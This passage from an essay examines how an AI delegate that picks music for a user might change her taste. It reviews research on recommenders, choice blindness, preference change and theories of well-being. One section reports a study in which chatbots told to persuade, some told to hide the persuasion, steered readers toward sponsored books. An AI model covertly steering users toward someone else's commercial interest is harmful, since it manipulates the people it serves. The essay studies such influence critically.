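The 0.2 is her sensitivity. At zero she would choose by coin toss, and at a very high value she would always pick the genre she values more. Economists use rules like this to predict real choices. Ellis and Huang fitted a model of risk-taking with logit errors to each subject's 13 choices, and it predicted 75% of new choices, about as well as the AI agent did.

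Mira makes 100 hidden-pick choices in month 1, before the delegate takes over, and another 100 in month 12. The first model predicts electronic every time.

| Whose choices | Folk | Electronic | First model's matches out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira, month 1 | 8 | 6 | 40 |
| Similar listeners without a delegate, month 12 | 8 | 7 | 45 |
| Mira, month 12 | 5 | 9 | 69 |

The match rises by 29 points. Ordinary drift accounts for 5 of them, since similar listeners would have moved that much without a delegate. The other 24 points are associated with the delegate, and the model learned nothing during the year. Jonas's first model, by contrast, still matches only 40 of his choices in month 12, while his current model, which predicts folk, matches 60, so his delegate's 20-point gain comes entirely from learning.

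The sensitivity has little effect on how much of the rise comes from drift and how much from the delegate. If Mira's were 1 instead of 0.2, the first model's match would rise from 12 to 98, compared with 27 for similar listeners, and drift would still account for about a sixth of the increase.

A rise in this test shows influence, which may be harmless. Suppose the delegate had correctly guessed that Mira preferred folk, played nothing else, and raised her valuation of folk from 8 to 10. An unchanged model that predicts folk would go from 60 matches to 69, because people with stronger preferences are easier to predict. The delegate would have influenced her, but only by strengthening a preference she already had.

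The first model can also miss a change. If Mira's taste within electronic music moved from gentle to harsh, a model that predicts only the genre would score the same as before. Keeping a model unchanged also requires freezing both its stored notes on the user and the underlying language model. When Ellis and Huang gave agents a person's choices and written instructions that pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A company that swapped one for the other mid-year would see the match change for reasons unrelated to Mira.

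### When there is no record from before

Many companies will start checking only after the delegate has been running for months. The obvious substitute for the missing choices is asking users what they like or used to like.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies how far such answers can be trusted. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 about people's preferences over AI responses. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated how important qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them. They then had a median of six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four AI models responded to the same opening prompt, and the participant rated every response. The study covers 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

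For each of seven qualities, the researchers chose a measurable feature of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. If stated priorities guide ratings, people who say they care more about safety should reward cautionary phrases more. On average across the seven qualities, a stronger stated priority changed the reward by 0.09 rating points on a 100-point scale, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strongest feature was length, which the survey never asked about, and an answer one standard deviation longer earned 5.56 more points.

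Part of this gap comes from measurement, because most of the text features barely correlated with the qualities people said they saw in the answers. When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model, people gave higher ratings to models strong on the qualities they valued. People's concrete requests were more informative about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. This suggests that we would learn little about what Mira will play tonight from hearing that she values good songwriting, and might learn more from her asking for "fewer drum machines", though music may differ from AI answers.

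Asking people whether their preferences have changed can miss changes in what they choose. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them their own 2023 descriptions of how they wanted AI to behave. 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it when given the chance. Their preferences may have been stable, but a general description is also easy to agree with, and it may stay true while specific choices change. For example, Mira could endorse "I like music with feeling in it" in both months.

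People are also poor judges of which system matches them. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agent that learned from choices did better for 46% of subjects, the agent that followed written instructions did better for 28%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, 44% chose the worse-matching agent to act for them, even with money at stake. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, so they mispredicted which would do better.

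The 44% figure is probably somewhat too high. With only 13 test questions, one lucky prediction adds almost 8 points to an agent's score, so some people who seemed to choose the worse agent may have chosen the better one. Still, a user's decision to keep a delegate is weak evidence that the delegate predicts their choices well.

The written instructions did worse largely because people found them hard to write. When an AI model wrote a description from each subject's 13 choices, an agent following that description got 73% right, about as good as an agent given the choices themselves. A company without an early record could therefore look for old choices, such as playlists a user made before the delegate arrived, before resorting to a questionnaire. An earlier recommender may have influenced those choices, so they show Mira's taste when the delegate arrived rather than a taste uninfluenced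 by any system.

### Too few choices

Mira made 100 choices on each date, more than most users would put up with, and the margin of error on the 29-point rise is still about 13 points either way. With 20 choices on each date it would be about 30 points, and the company could not tell whether she had changed at all. The 5 points of drift are even harder to detect. Reliably distinguishing 40% from 45% takes roughly 1,500 choices on each date, so a company has to pool many listeners to measure the baseline.

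Real data on individuals are often thinner than this. Chen and colleagues found that people differ in stable ways, especially in how much they reward length. But when they split each person's conversations at random into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. Their simulations gave correlations about this low even when the stable differences were real, so the low correlation was due to the small number of conversations. Adding personal information to a prediction model that already used everyone's data raised its accuracy from 65.8% by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of people in general, with no personal information, added 1.11 points.

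Kirk and colleagues found something similar with real users, who picked a favourite from four models' unlabelled first answers. A model tuned to the user's own past ratings won 31.8% of the time and one tuned on everyone's ratings won 28.5%, compared with 25% by chance.

If a model learns this little about a person from six conversations, a company that sees a large rise in match after a short history should suspect that something other than learning caused it. The suspicion is weaker for a delegate with a year of daily music, because it has far more to learn from.

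People are also inconsistent, which limits how well any model can match them. When participants in PRISM-X rated and ranked the same four conversations, their top-rated model was also their top-ranked model only 68.8% of the time. A company that expects a model to match people's choices 100% of the time will mistake an excellent model for a mediocre one.

### Comparison groups that use delegates too

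The baseline requires people without a delegate, who may become scarce. Among PRISM-X participants, the share who had never used a language model fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025. If the same happened with music delegates, a comparison group would contain many people whose taste had moved the same way as Mira's.

Suppose half of the similar listeners use a delegate like Mira's without the company knowing. Their average match in month 12 would be 57 instead of 45, halfway between the baseline and Mira's match. The company would then attribute 17 points to ordinary drift and only 12 to its delegate. As more of the similar listeners used delegates, the company would attribute even less of the change to its own.

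People who avoid delegates may also differ from those who sign up, for instance by caring more about music. Li and colleagues describe a four-week study of chatbot use with a similar problem. The randomly assigned conditions had no significant effect on the measured outcomes, but people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because they chose how much to use it, the study cannot show that the extra use caused the difference.

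A company can stop people's own choices from skewing the comparison by making some new users wait. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a design for online experiments, which Hohnhold and colleagues proposed in 2015, with three random groups. One never gets the new product, one gets it from the start, and one switches to it partway through. After the switch, two groups have the same product and differ only in how long they have had it, so researchers can attribute any difference between them to the longer exposure. For music, some people who sign up in January would get the delegate only in December. On Mira's numbers, they would match the first model 45 times in 100 on the day they get the delegate, while people who had used it all year would match 69 times.

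People who are made to wait can still use another company's delegate in the meantime. The design then measures the effect of the delegate being studied relative to whatever people would otherwise use. A company deciding whether to change its own product can use that figure, but it will understate how far delegates as a whole have moved people's tastes.

### Offer tests that end too soon

An offer test can fail because it is too short to revive the old taste. Suppose Mira's valuations move a fifth of the remaining way back to the baseline each month after the old mix of music returns. The table shows how often the first model, which still predicts electronic music, would then match her hidden-pick choices.

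| Months of the old mix | First model's matches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 |
| 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 58 |
| 6 | 52 |
| 12 | 47 |

The drop is 4 points after one month and 11 after three, both within the 13-point margin for 100 choices. A company that stopped measuring then could conclude that Mira had come to prefer electronic music, when her taste was returning to folk. The recovery rate is invented, and real tastes may return faster or not at all. But Luo and colleagues could still detect the effect of a week-long campaign on late-night viewing eight weeks later, though the campaign boosted at most one clip per user. The effect of a year of daily picks seems unlikely to wear off sooner.

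The offer also has to be easy to accept. If Mira had to find the folk herself, at her usual effort of 1 point, while the delegate supplied electronic with no effort on her part, she would choose electronic 50 times in 100 even after her valuations had fully returned to the baseline. The company would then mistake a difference of 5 percentage points caused by effort for a lasting change in taste.

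The test can also disturb the delegate. If the delegate keeps learning during the offer, it may respond to a few folk plays by changing the whole mix, and the company would no longer know what it had offered. The sleep clips seem to have changed users' feeds this way. The company can guard against this by keeping the choices from the offer test out of the delegate's training data until the test is over. Because it is harder to decide in advance how long the test should run, repeating the hidden-pick choices every month or two and stopping only once the match has levelled off is safer than fixing an end date.

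## Finding out how the taste moved

The fixed-model test attributes 24 points of the change in Mira's choices to the delegate, but it cannot show how a year of electronic music changed her. A company has to find that out before deciding how much to trust her new ranking. The new ranking is better informed than the old one if she discovered what is good in electronic music, but not if she only lost track of folk.

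### Five routes

At least five processes can lead a person to prefer an option that somebody else supplied.

| Route | What happens to Mira | How it would show | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | She finds out what unfamiliar music is like | Her expectations change most where she knew least, and she also likes similar music that the delegate never played | Learning |
| Repeated exposure | The music becomes familiar | Her liking changes with the number of hearings, though she can say nothing new about the music | Habituation |
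| Habit and lost skill | Letting the music run becomes automatic, and choosing gets harder | She picks folk when both genres are one tap away, but not when she has to look for it | Neither, unless she also starts to think less of folk |
| Owning the choice | She takes the delegate's pick for her own and concludes that she must like it | Her liking weakens when she sees who chose what | Sour grapes, because it depends on a hidden cause |
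| Making peace | She treats her evenings as settled and stops wanting the alternative | Her opinion of folk falls without her hearing any, and recovers once folk is on offer again | Sour grapes |

Habituation counts as adaptive on the wider reading of Elster but not on the narrow one, which requires frustration. Several of these processes can also occur at once, but most experiments on them measured only one or two.

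### Information about something unfamiliar

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested the information route on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that predicts how its users will rate films. They followed more than 1,000 users for six months. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films the site would most readily recommend into three groups. The site recommended films from the first group only. In surveys, users said what they expected of unseen films from the first two groups, so they saw the second group's titles without a recommendation. The third group was a control, neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

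Users watched 1.2% of the control films. Seeing a title in a survey added 0.2 percentage points and a recommendation added 1.8, so predicting that a user would like a film had much more effect than reminding them it existed. Recommendations also moved users' expectations towards the site's predicted rating, mainly for films they had been unsure about, and made them more likely to open a recommended film's details page.

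We would expect this pattern if people were learning, since someone who already knows what to expect has little left to find out. The researchers could only re-measure expectations for films that users had not yet watched, so they probably missed the people whom a recommendation convinced most. They measured what people expected and watched, which does not show whether anyone's taste in films changed.

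Watching a film also seemed to inform users about similar films, while a recommendation alone did not. Mira's delegate plays music instead of recommending it, so from a year of its picks she could learn about electronic music as a whole but would learn almost nothing about folk.

In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius and colleagues found that people's ratings shifted towards the ratings a recommender had predicted for them. A rating cannot show whether these people enjoyed the item more or only used the displayed number as a starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. Either way, a recommender that learns from these ratings is partly learning from its own predictions.

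People can also learn from an option they did not ask for. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of preference, for a five-minute text conversation. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

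Most of the gap between the two groups comes from people who talked to a human stranger and moved away from AI. In that group, 62% had chosen AI before the conversation, and 45.5% chose it afterwards. Among people who talked to an AI for five minutes, 68% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share barely rose.

The comparison is rough because the first question was about the experience participants had just recalled and the second was about a future one. The groups also differed a little from the start, perhaps because the researchers moved people to the AI when no human partner turned up within three minutes.

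Beliefs changed in a way that fits this reading. Before the conversation, fear of being judged was one of the main differences between people who chose an AI and people who chose a human. Those who then talked to a human found strangers about one standard deviation less judgmental than they had expected. The AI also gave more emotional support than people had expected, but people who had asked for a human and got one received less support than they had hoped for. This resembles Elster's labourer finding out what city life is like, although people made the second choice minutes after the conversation and nobody knows how long the change lasted.

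### Repeated exposure

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this effect were enough to change a taste, any delegate would give its user a taste for what it chose just by continuing to choose it.

Shi and colleagues ran a longer trial with OpenAI that tests this fairly directly. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and the end, the 981 people in the final analysis said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

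| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% |

All three groups talked to the same chatbot every day, but the group that kept to non-personal topics did not change its preference, so familiarity with the chatbot was not enough. The people whose preference changed had talked with it about the kind of topic the question was about, or had been free to, and so had found out what that was like. Over the same month, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

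The trial has limits. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and dropped those who missed too many days, and people who disliked the daily chats may have been more likely to miss them. Participants reported what they would choose, but the researchers didn't check whom they later turned to. These limits apply to all three groups, so they don't easily explain why preferences stayed the same only in the non-personal group.

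Repeated exposure can also make people like something less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made the model warmer or more reserved by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity, and assigned each person to one of five settings. In the first session, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm models had fallen and ratings of the reserved ones had risen by almost the same amount.

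This counts against any model in which tastes drift towards whatever people encounter, as in the equation that Wei and colleagues used for their image and text generators. Here the change depended on the option, as people tired of one with immediate charm and came to like a plain one more. A delegate that judged its picks by the first week's reactions would favour the charming ones. Kirk and colleagues draw the same lesson for AI models that developers train on ratings of single conversations.

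### Habit and the effort of choosing

Kirk and colleagues also separated liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Over the four weeks, people's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale, even for models whose appeal was falling. People who had talked to warmer models were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship at the end of the month. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. The month of warm conversations did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with reserved ones.

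The researchers sorted participants by whether their liking and their wanting had gone up or down, and 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less. That figure is not very alarming on its own, because a quarter of people would land in this group if liking and wanting each rose or fell by chance. The randomised comparison is better evidence, and the effect was modest. Talking to a warm model instead of a reserved one put about one extra person in every 23 into the group. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and a person can be sad to lose something without depending on it.

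Wanting without liking does not fit either side of Elster's distinction. The fox copes by wanting the grapes less, whereas these people had what they wanted every weekday, liked it less and wanted it more. In a delegate's records, this would appear as steady or rising use with falling ratings. Mira's record differs because she rates the music highly.

None of these experiments measured whether people get worse at choosing for themselves after someone else has chosen for them for a while. Such an effect is plausible, and it could make a company see a change of taste where none had occurred. Suppose a listener's valuations had drifted only as far as the baseline, to 8 for folk and 7 for electronic. After a year with a delegate, she no longer knows which folk musicians are recording, and the effort of finding good folk has risen from 1 point a month to 3.

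| Situation | Value of folk | Value of electronic | Choices of electronic out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-pick choice, both genres equally easy | 8 | 7 | 45 |
| Ordinary evening, old effort | 8 − 1 = 7 | 7 | 50 |
| Ordinary evening, after losing track of folk | 8 − 3 = 5 | 7 | 60 |

Her taste is the same in all three rows. A company that looked only at ordinary evenings would record a listener moving steadily towards electronic music, and only the hidden-pick choices would show that she still prefers folk. The remedy is also different, because she needs folk to be easy to find again and doesn't need to relearn a taste.

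The effort an option takes can still lead to a real change in the user's taste later. An option that takes too much trouble is almost out of reach, and she may eventually stop missing it.

### Taking someone else's choice for one's own

Delegates make it hard to tell who chose what. A listener's history page may show a year of the delegate's picks under a heading such as "your favourites", and she may come to believe that they are. A group of Swedish researchers has spent years studying what happens when people mistake a choice they did not make for their own, which the group calls choice blindness.

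For *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues invited supermarket shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and say which they preferred. The researchers secretly switched the contents of the containers, then asked the shoppers to sample their favourite again and explain the choice. The Psychologist reported that shoppers often failed to notice the switch, even between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, and that an attempt to make them care more about the outcome did not help.

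People can miss a switch without coming to like the other jam. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether preferences also change. Forty people, mostly students, looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For six pairs, they then picked up the photograph and explained their choice, but for three of those six the researchers had used a card trick to swap in the face they had rejected. Participants noticed about a third of the swaps, counting the ones they mentioned only at the end. After the first round, they went through all 15 pairs again without any tricks.

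Participants chose the same face again 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap and 56.6% of the time after a swap. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so more often than not they picked the face they had originally turned down. They also rated these faces higher at the end, when each photograph appeared on its own.

The researchers then checked whether looking at a face for longer could be enough to make people like it more. In a second experiment, 20 people went through the swap procedure. Another 20 spent ten seconds holding a photo of either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and they knew which it was.

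| Condition | Same choice again, after holding the chosen face | Same choice again, after holding the rejected face |
|---|---|---|
| Card trick, so people thought they had chosen it | 83.3% | 61.6% |
| Open exposure, so people knew which it was | 88.3% | 78.3% |

Johansson and colleagues conclude that exposure cannot be the mechanism, because the 10-point drop after open exposure was not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 20 people. Taken at face value, the figures are consistent with exposure explaining up to half of the drop after a swap, and the mistaken belief that one chose the face could explain the rest. The researchers also analysed each pair as a separate observation, although every person supplied six, which makes their results look more certain than they are. The size of the effect is still hard to explain unless the mistaken belief played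 some role.

To explain why the belief would matter, Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, which holds that people partly work out what they like by observing what they do. A person holding a photograph they think they picked infers that they find this sort of face attractive. The rival explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that Elster used to explain the fox's change of mind. In related work, the group found that people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one, which suggests that the people who missed it felt no conflict that needed relieving.

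If that is right, the process differs from the fox's, but it fails Colburn's test in the same way. Nobody can go on thinking "I must like this, since I chose it" after finding out that they didn't choose it. Consistent with this, people who noticed a swap went back to their original face 82.5% of the time. But noticing was not randomly assigned, and people with stronger preferences may be better at it.

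Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the procedure to the kind of work that trains AI models. Fifty online workers read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. Four times, each worker then saw the rejected response on the next page, under a heading that said they had chosen it, and was asked to give reasons. Workers missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

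The study shows misattribution, but it does not show that anyone's taste changed, because the participants never chose again. Wu found that some workers who had not reported a swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually selected, so at least part of their original judgement remained. Many of the preferences may also have been weak to begin with, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

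Misattribution can harm a company even when the listener's taste hasn't changed, because a value learner may treat the mistaken endorsement as evidence. Wu trained reward models, which learn to score responses from comparisons like these, after swapping some of the labels at random. The gap between the scores of better and worse responses halved when about 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller model, and about 33% in the larger one. The usual accuracy measure barely changed at the lower levels of error. A delegate that counts a listener's approval of "her" playlist as new evidence that she likes it could also go wrong without the usual checks showing it.

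### Does choosing change a preference or reveal it?

Before research on choice blindness, most of the evidence that choosing something makes people like it more came from the free-choice paradigm, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this spreading, and for half a century they took it as proof that choices change preferences.

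Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued in 2010 that spreading can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Ratings are noisy. Suppose a listener gives two albums 7 out of 10, but her settled opinion of album A is 6 and of album B is 8. When she has to choose, she will usually take B. When she rates them again, her ratings will tend to fall near her settled opinions:

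spread = (change in chosen album) − (change in rejected album) = (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2

Her opinion of both albums has stayed the same throughout. The choice only revealed which of the two ratings had been too low.

Chen and Risen tested this by having participants rate the items twice before choosing, so the choice could not have influenced either rating. The ratings still showed spreading. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, found the same pattern in 10,000 simulated experiments in which every preference stayed fixed.

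Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the mathematical proof behind the objection is wrong as stated, though a qualified version can be proved. *When Flexibility Is Stable* reports a reply by Sagarin and Skowronski, who argued that the objection matters less the more random people's choices are. Both points are fair, but neither changes the finding that spreading appeared in real participants who had not yet chosen anything.

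A better reply is to design experiments that avoid the problem. In a blind choice, people think they are choosing, but their choice contains no information about what they like. Sharot and colleagues asked participants to choose between two holiday destinations shown too briefly to read, but actually showed them nonsense. Participants later rated the destinations they believed they had chosen more highly. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* found the same effect for faces, with 20 participants. Choice blindness experiments serve a similar purpose, because the researchers decide at random which photograph a person ends up holding.

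Izuma and Murayama pooled the four results that had dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of 18 traditional studies. A later meta-analysis of studies free of the problem, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, also found that choosing changes preferences. However, *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports a new experiment in which people compared the items directly and showed no change after choosing. On balance, choosing probably changes liking, but by much less than psychologists once thought.

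It is also unclear how long the change lasts. In a separate study of ordinary rather than blind choices, Sharot and colleagues reported that some changes were still there three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this, partly because the study reported no significant difference then between ratings made after a choice and ratings in a control condition where the choice came last.

The objection applies to a company's logs. An analyst who divides songs into those a listener kept and those she skipped might find that her ratings of the kept songs rose and her ratings of the skipped ones fell. Some of that gap would appear even if her taste had not changed, because keeping a song shows that she liked it more than her first rating suggested. The hidden-pick choices avoid this problem because the company fixes the two genres in advance instead of sorting them by what she later chose.

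### Steered purchases

A delegate's picks may also serve somebody else's interests, and the person may never notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using a search page or an AI chatbot. They had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better suited to the readers than the rest.

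| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but in neutral terms | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

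After choosing, each reader could keep the book or take one dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the persuaded readers really wanted their books. That is possible, but most readers in every condition took the dollar, so the test could easily miss a small drop in how much they valued the book. Many readers may also have been close to indifferent between dozens of books, and a chatbot can sway such a reader without changing what they like. Chatbot users enjoyed the experience more than search page users did, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

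The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. This is close to the disclosure test for Mira, with real money at stake. Among readers whom the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. Among readers who had used the search page, the share hardly changed.

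Most of the keepers therefore stood by a choice that someone else had steered. This doesn't show whether they came to like the book for good reasons or found reasons once they owned it. Crisp's point about subliminal advertising applies here too. The readers had also known the book for only a few minutes, and nobody recorded whether they ever read it.

### Making peace with what seems settled

The process closest to Elster's fable has the weakest experimental support here. His fox lowers his opinion of the grapes he can't reach, so people should come to like the option they didn't get less. In the better-designed experiments, it is mostly their opinion of the option they ended up with that changes. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, ratings of the chosen faces rose and ratings of the unchosen faces didn't change. Sharot and colleagues found the same for holidays. By the final ratings in Johansson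 and colleagues' first experiment, people liked the swapped-in face more, but they did not like their original choice significantly less.

Older studies often found that people's ratings of the rejected item fell after they chose. But Izuma and Murayama's simulations produced the same drop from noise alone when both items were attractive, so some of the apparent sour grapes may have been the artefact Chen and Risen identified.

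These results don't show that people rarely make peace in this way. The fox changes his mind because he can't have the grapes, but these participants could choose the rejected face or holiday a few minutes later, so they had little to make peace with. Shi and colleagues came a little closer when they gave an AI partner to people who had asked for a human. Those people were more likely to choose AI next time than people who had asked for a human and got one. But they were free to choose again, and they also now believed that the AI gave more support than they had expected, which is a different kind of reason for choosing it.

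Mira's numbers look more like sour grapes than any of these results do, because her rating of folk has fallen further from the baseline than her rating of electronic has risen. The experiments on choosing suggest that most of the change would be in her rating of electronic. So it is worth asking her whether she ever thought of changing the music, and what she expected to happen if she did. Someone who had come to see the playlist as simply what plays in the evening may have accepted it, even though they could have changed it with a few taps.

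### What carries over to a delegate

None of these experiments had a delegate make people's choices for months. The longest, on MovieLens, lasted half a year, but its users picked their own films. The chatbot trials lasted four weeks, and the studies of faces and AI responses took a single session. Simulated users cannot replace such an experiment, because their preferences change by whatever rule the programmer gives them.

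A delegate might change people more than these experiments did. It makes thousands of picks, so a small effect on each can add up. It can also combine several processes, since the same playlist informs a listener, becomes familiar to her and appears under her own name. But people in the choice-blindness studies explained "their" choice out loud, which may have helped persuade them, and people rarely explain a dinner playlist. A taste in music formed over twenty years is also probably harder to shift than an opinion of a stranger's face.

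The results are more useful as a guide to what to test. To check whether listeners mistake the delegate's picks for their own, a company could randomly assign some listeners to a version that labels who picked each track. If their tastes moved less than everyone else's, mistaken ownership would explain part of the change. To check whether listeners have learned about the music, the company could include unfamiliar artists from both genres in the hidden-pick choices. A listener who has learned what is good in electronic music should often prefer new electronic artists to new folk ones, while one who has only grown fond of the same two hundred tracks may not.

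## Judging whether satisfying an adapted taste serves the person

A company could establish that its delegate changed Mira's taste, and how, and still not know whether playing her electronic music is good for her. That depends on what makes a person's life go well, and philosophers have several theories about this that lead to different conclusions about Mira.

### Five theories applied to Mira

On the simplest theory, a life goes better the more the person enjoys it. Suppose Mira's valuations measure enjoyment. The table compares her first year with the delegate to two alternatives: a year of choosing folk for herself, and a year with a delegate that guessed her taste correctly and left it unchanged.

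| First year | Points a month, months 1–6 | Points a month, months 7–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira chooses folk herself | 7 | 7 | 84 |
| Her delegate plays electronic | 6 | 9 | 90 |
| A delegate that guessed right plays folk | 8 | 8 | 96 |

The delegate misread Mira but has still done better for her than she would have done for herself. It has done worse than a delegate that read her correctly, though it would catch up after 18 months, because she now gets 9 points a month with it and would get 8 with the other. If hearing folk every evening had raised her liking for it to 10, her own delegate would never catch up. Someone who holds this theory has no objection to the way her taste arose. They need to know that she enjoys the music, and continued use is poor evidence of that, since some people in the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues came to want their AI companion more while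 liking it less.

According to desire theories, how well a life goes depends on whether the person gets what they want. Mira has ranked electronic first since month 7 and gets it, so she is doing well by her actual desires. For the six months before that, she ranked folk first and didn't get it, although she did get the rest she had signed up for. Her other desires count too. If she still wants to keep up with the folk musicians she used to follow, that desire has gone unsatisfied all year, even if she rarely thinks about it. Asking her which genre she prefers wouldn't reveal that desire.

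People sometimes want things by mistake, so many desire theorists count only what a person would want with the relevant facts and experience. Mira's rating of 5 for folk rests on almost no recent listening, so we can't apply this theory to her until she has heard some good folk again. It is hard to decide how much she should hear. A few evenings may be too little to remind her what she liked, while several months could reshape her taste through the same repeated exposure that changed it before. If she ended up ranking folk first, nobody could tell how much of the change came from being better informed. A short, fair sample of both genres is probably the best compromise, but it wouldn't uncover an informed preference she already had.

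Other theories count a satisfied desire only if it arose in the right way. Elster and Colburn were writing about autonomy, but a theory of well-being could borrow their conditions. On Colburn's, Mira's liking for electronic music would probably count, and her low opinion of folk might not. These theories have trouble with desires that fail the condition. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, imagines Amy, whose parents forced her as a child to practise tennis relentlessly because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Stopping her from playing would clearly harm her, despite the terrible history of her desire. Similarly, if Mira's taste failed a historical condition, it would still be odd to conclude that the music she enjoys at dinner does her no good.

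Finally, some philosophers hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, friendship and the ability to think about how to live. Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) defends a version of this view for politics, with a list of central capabilities, meaning things people should be able to do and be. No plausible list would favour folk over electronic music, so on this view Mira's change of genre doesn't make her worse off.

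Her ability to choose might matter, though. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, explains how Nussbaum divides a capability into parts. Most children are born with the capacity to learn to read. Someone who has learned to read has the internal capability, and someone who also has books has the combined capability. Mira has access to every folk record, just as the reader has books. But a delegate could weaken her internal capability, such as her knowledge of which musicians are recording or her ability to hear what is good in their music. A company that points to its complete catalogue has shown only that the external conditions are in place.

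### Contentment with very little

The argument against treating people's contentment as evidence that they are doing well is strongest when they are severely deprived. LibreTexts quotes Sen's example of someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter but still rates their life highly, because they have learned to keep their desires realistic and take pleasure in "small mercies". Sen concludes that happiness and satisfied desire are bad measures of how well such a person is doing.

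Nussbaum came to share this worry partly because of Jayamma, an Indian labourer who worked at a brick kiln for less pay than the men and did not protest. That Jayamma had stopped wanting equal pay is an inference from these facts, and other explanations fit them equally well. She may have wanted it but thought that asking was useless, or feared losing her job.

Nussbaum had better evidence from women in Andhra Pradesh, who told her that having no electricity, teachers or buses was not a bad thing, since they had never known anything else. But people who say this may mean that they don't feel the lack, not that they prefer life without electricity. Nussbaum writes that her list goes against many women's preferences about their own lives, but qualifies this with "or so it seems".

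Breakey makes the same objection about Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage whom Nussbaum also describes. Vasanti seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She put up with it but hated it, so she had not come to prefer it. Breakey calls this learned helplessness, in which people stop acting on their wants because experience has taught them that nothing helps, or learned worthlessness, in which they come to believe their wants do not count.

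Larger studies don't settle how common real adaptation is. LibreTexts reports work by Tania Burchardt on people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who chose to stay. This doesn't show whether the poorer teenagers wanted education less, expected less from it, or needed the wages more. David Clark, reviewing research on developing countries, found only limited support for the adaptation argument.

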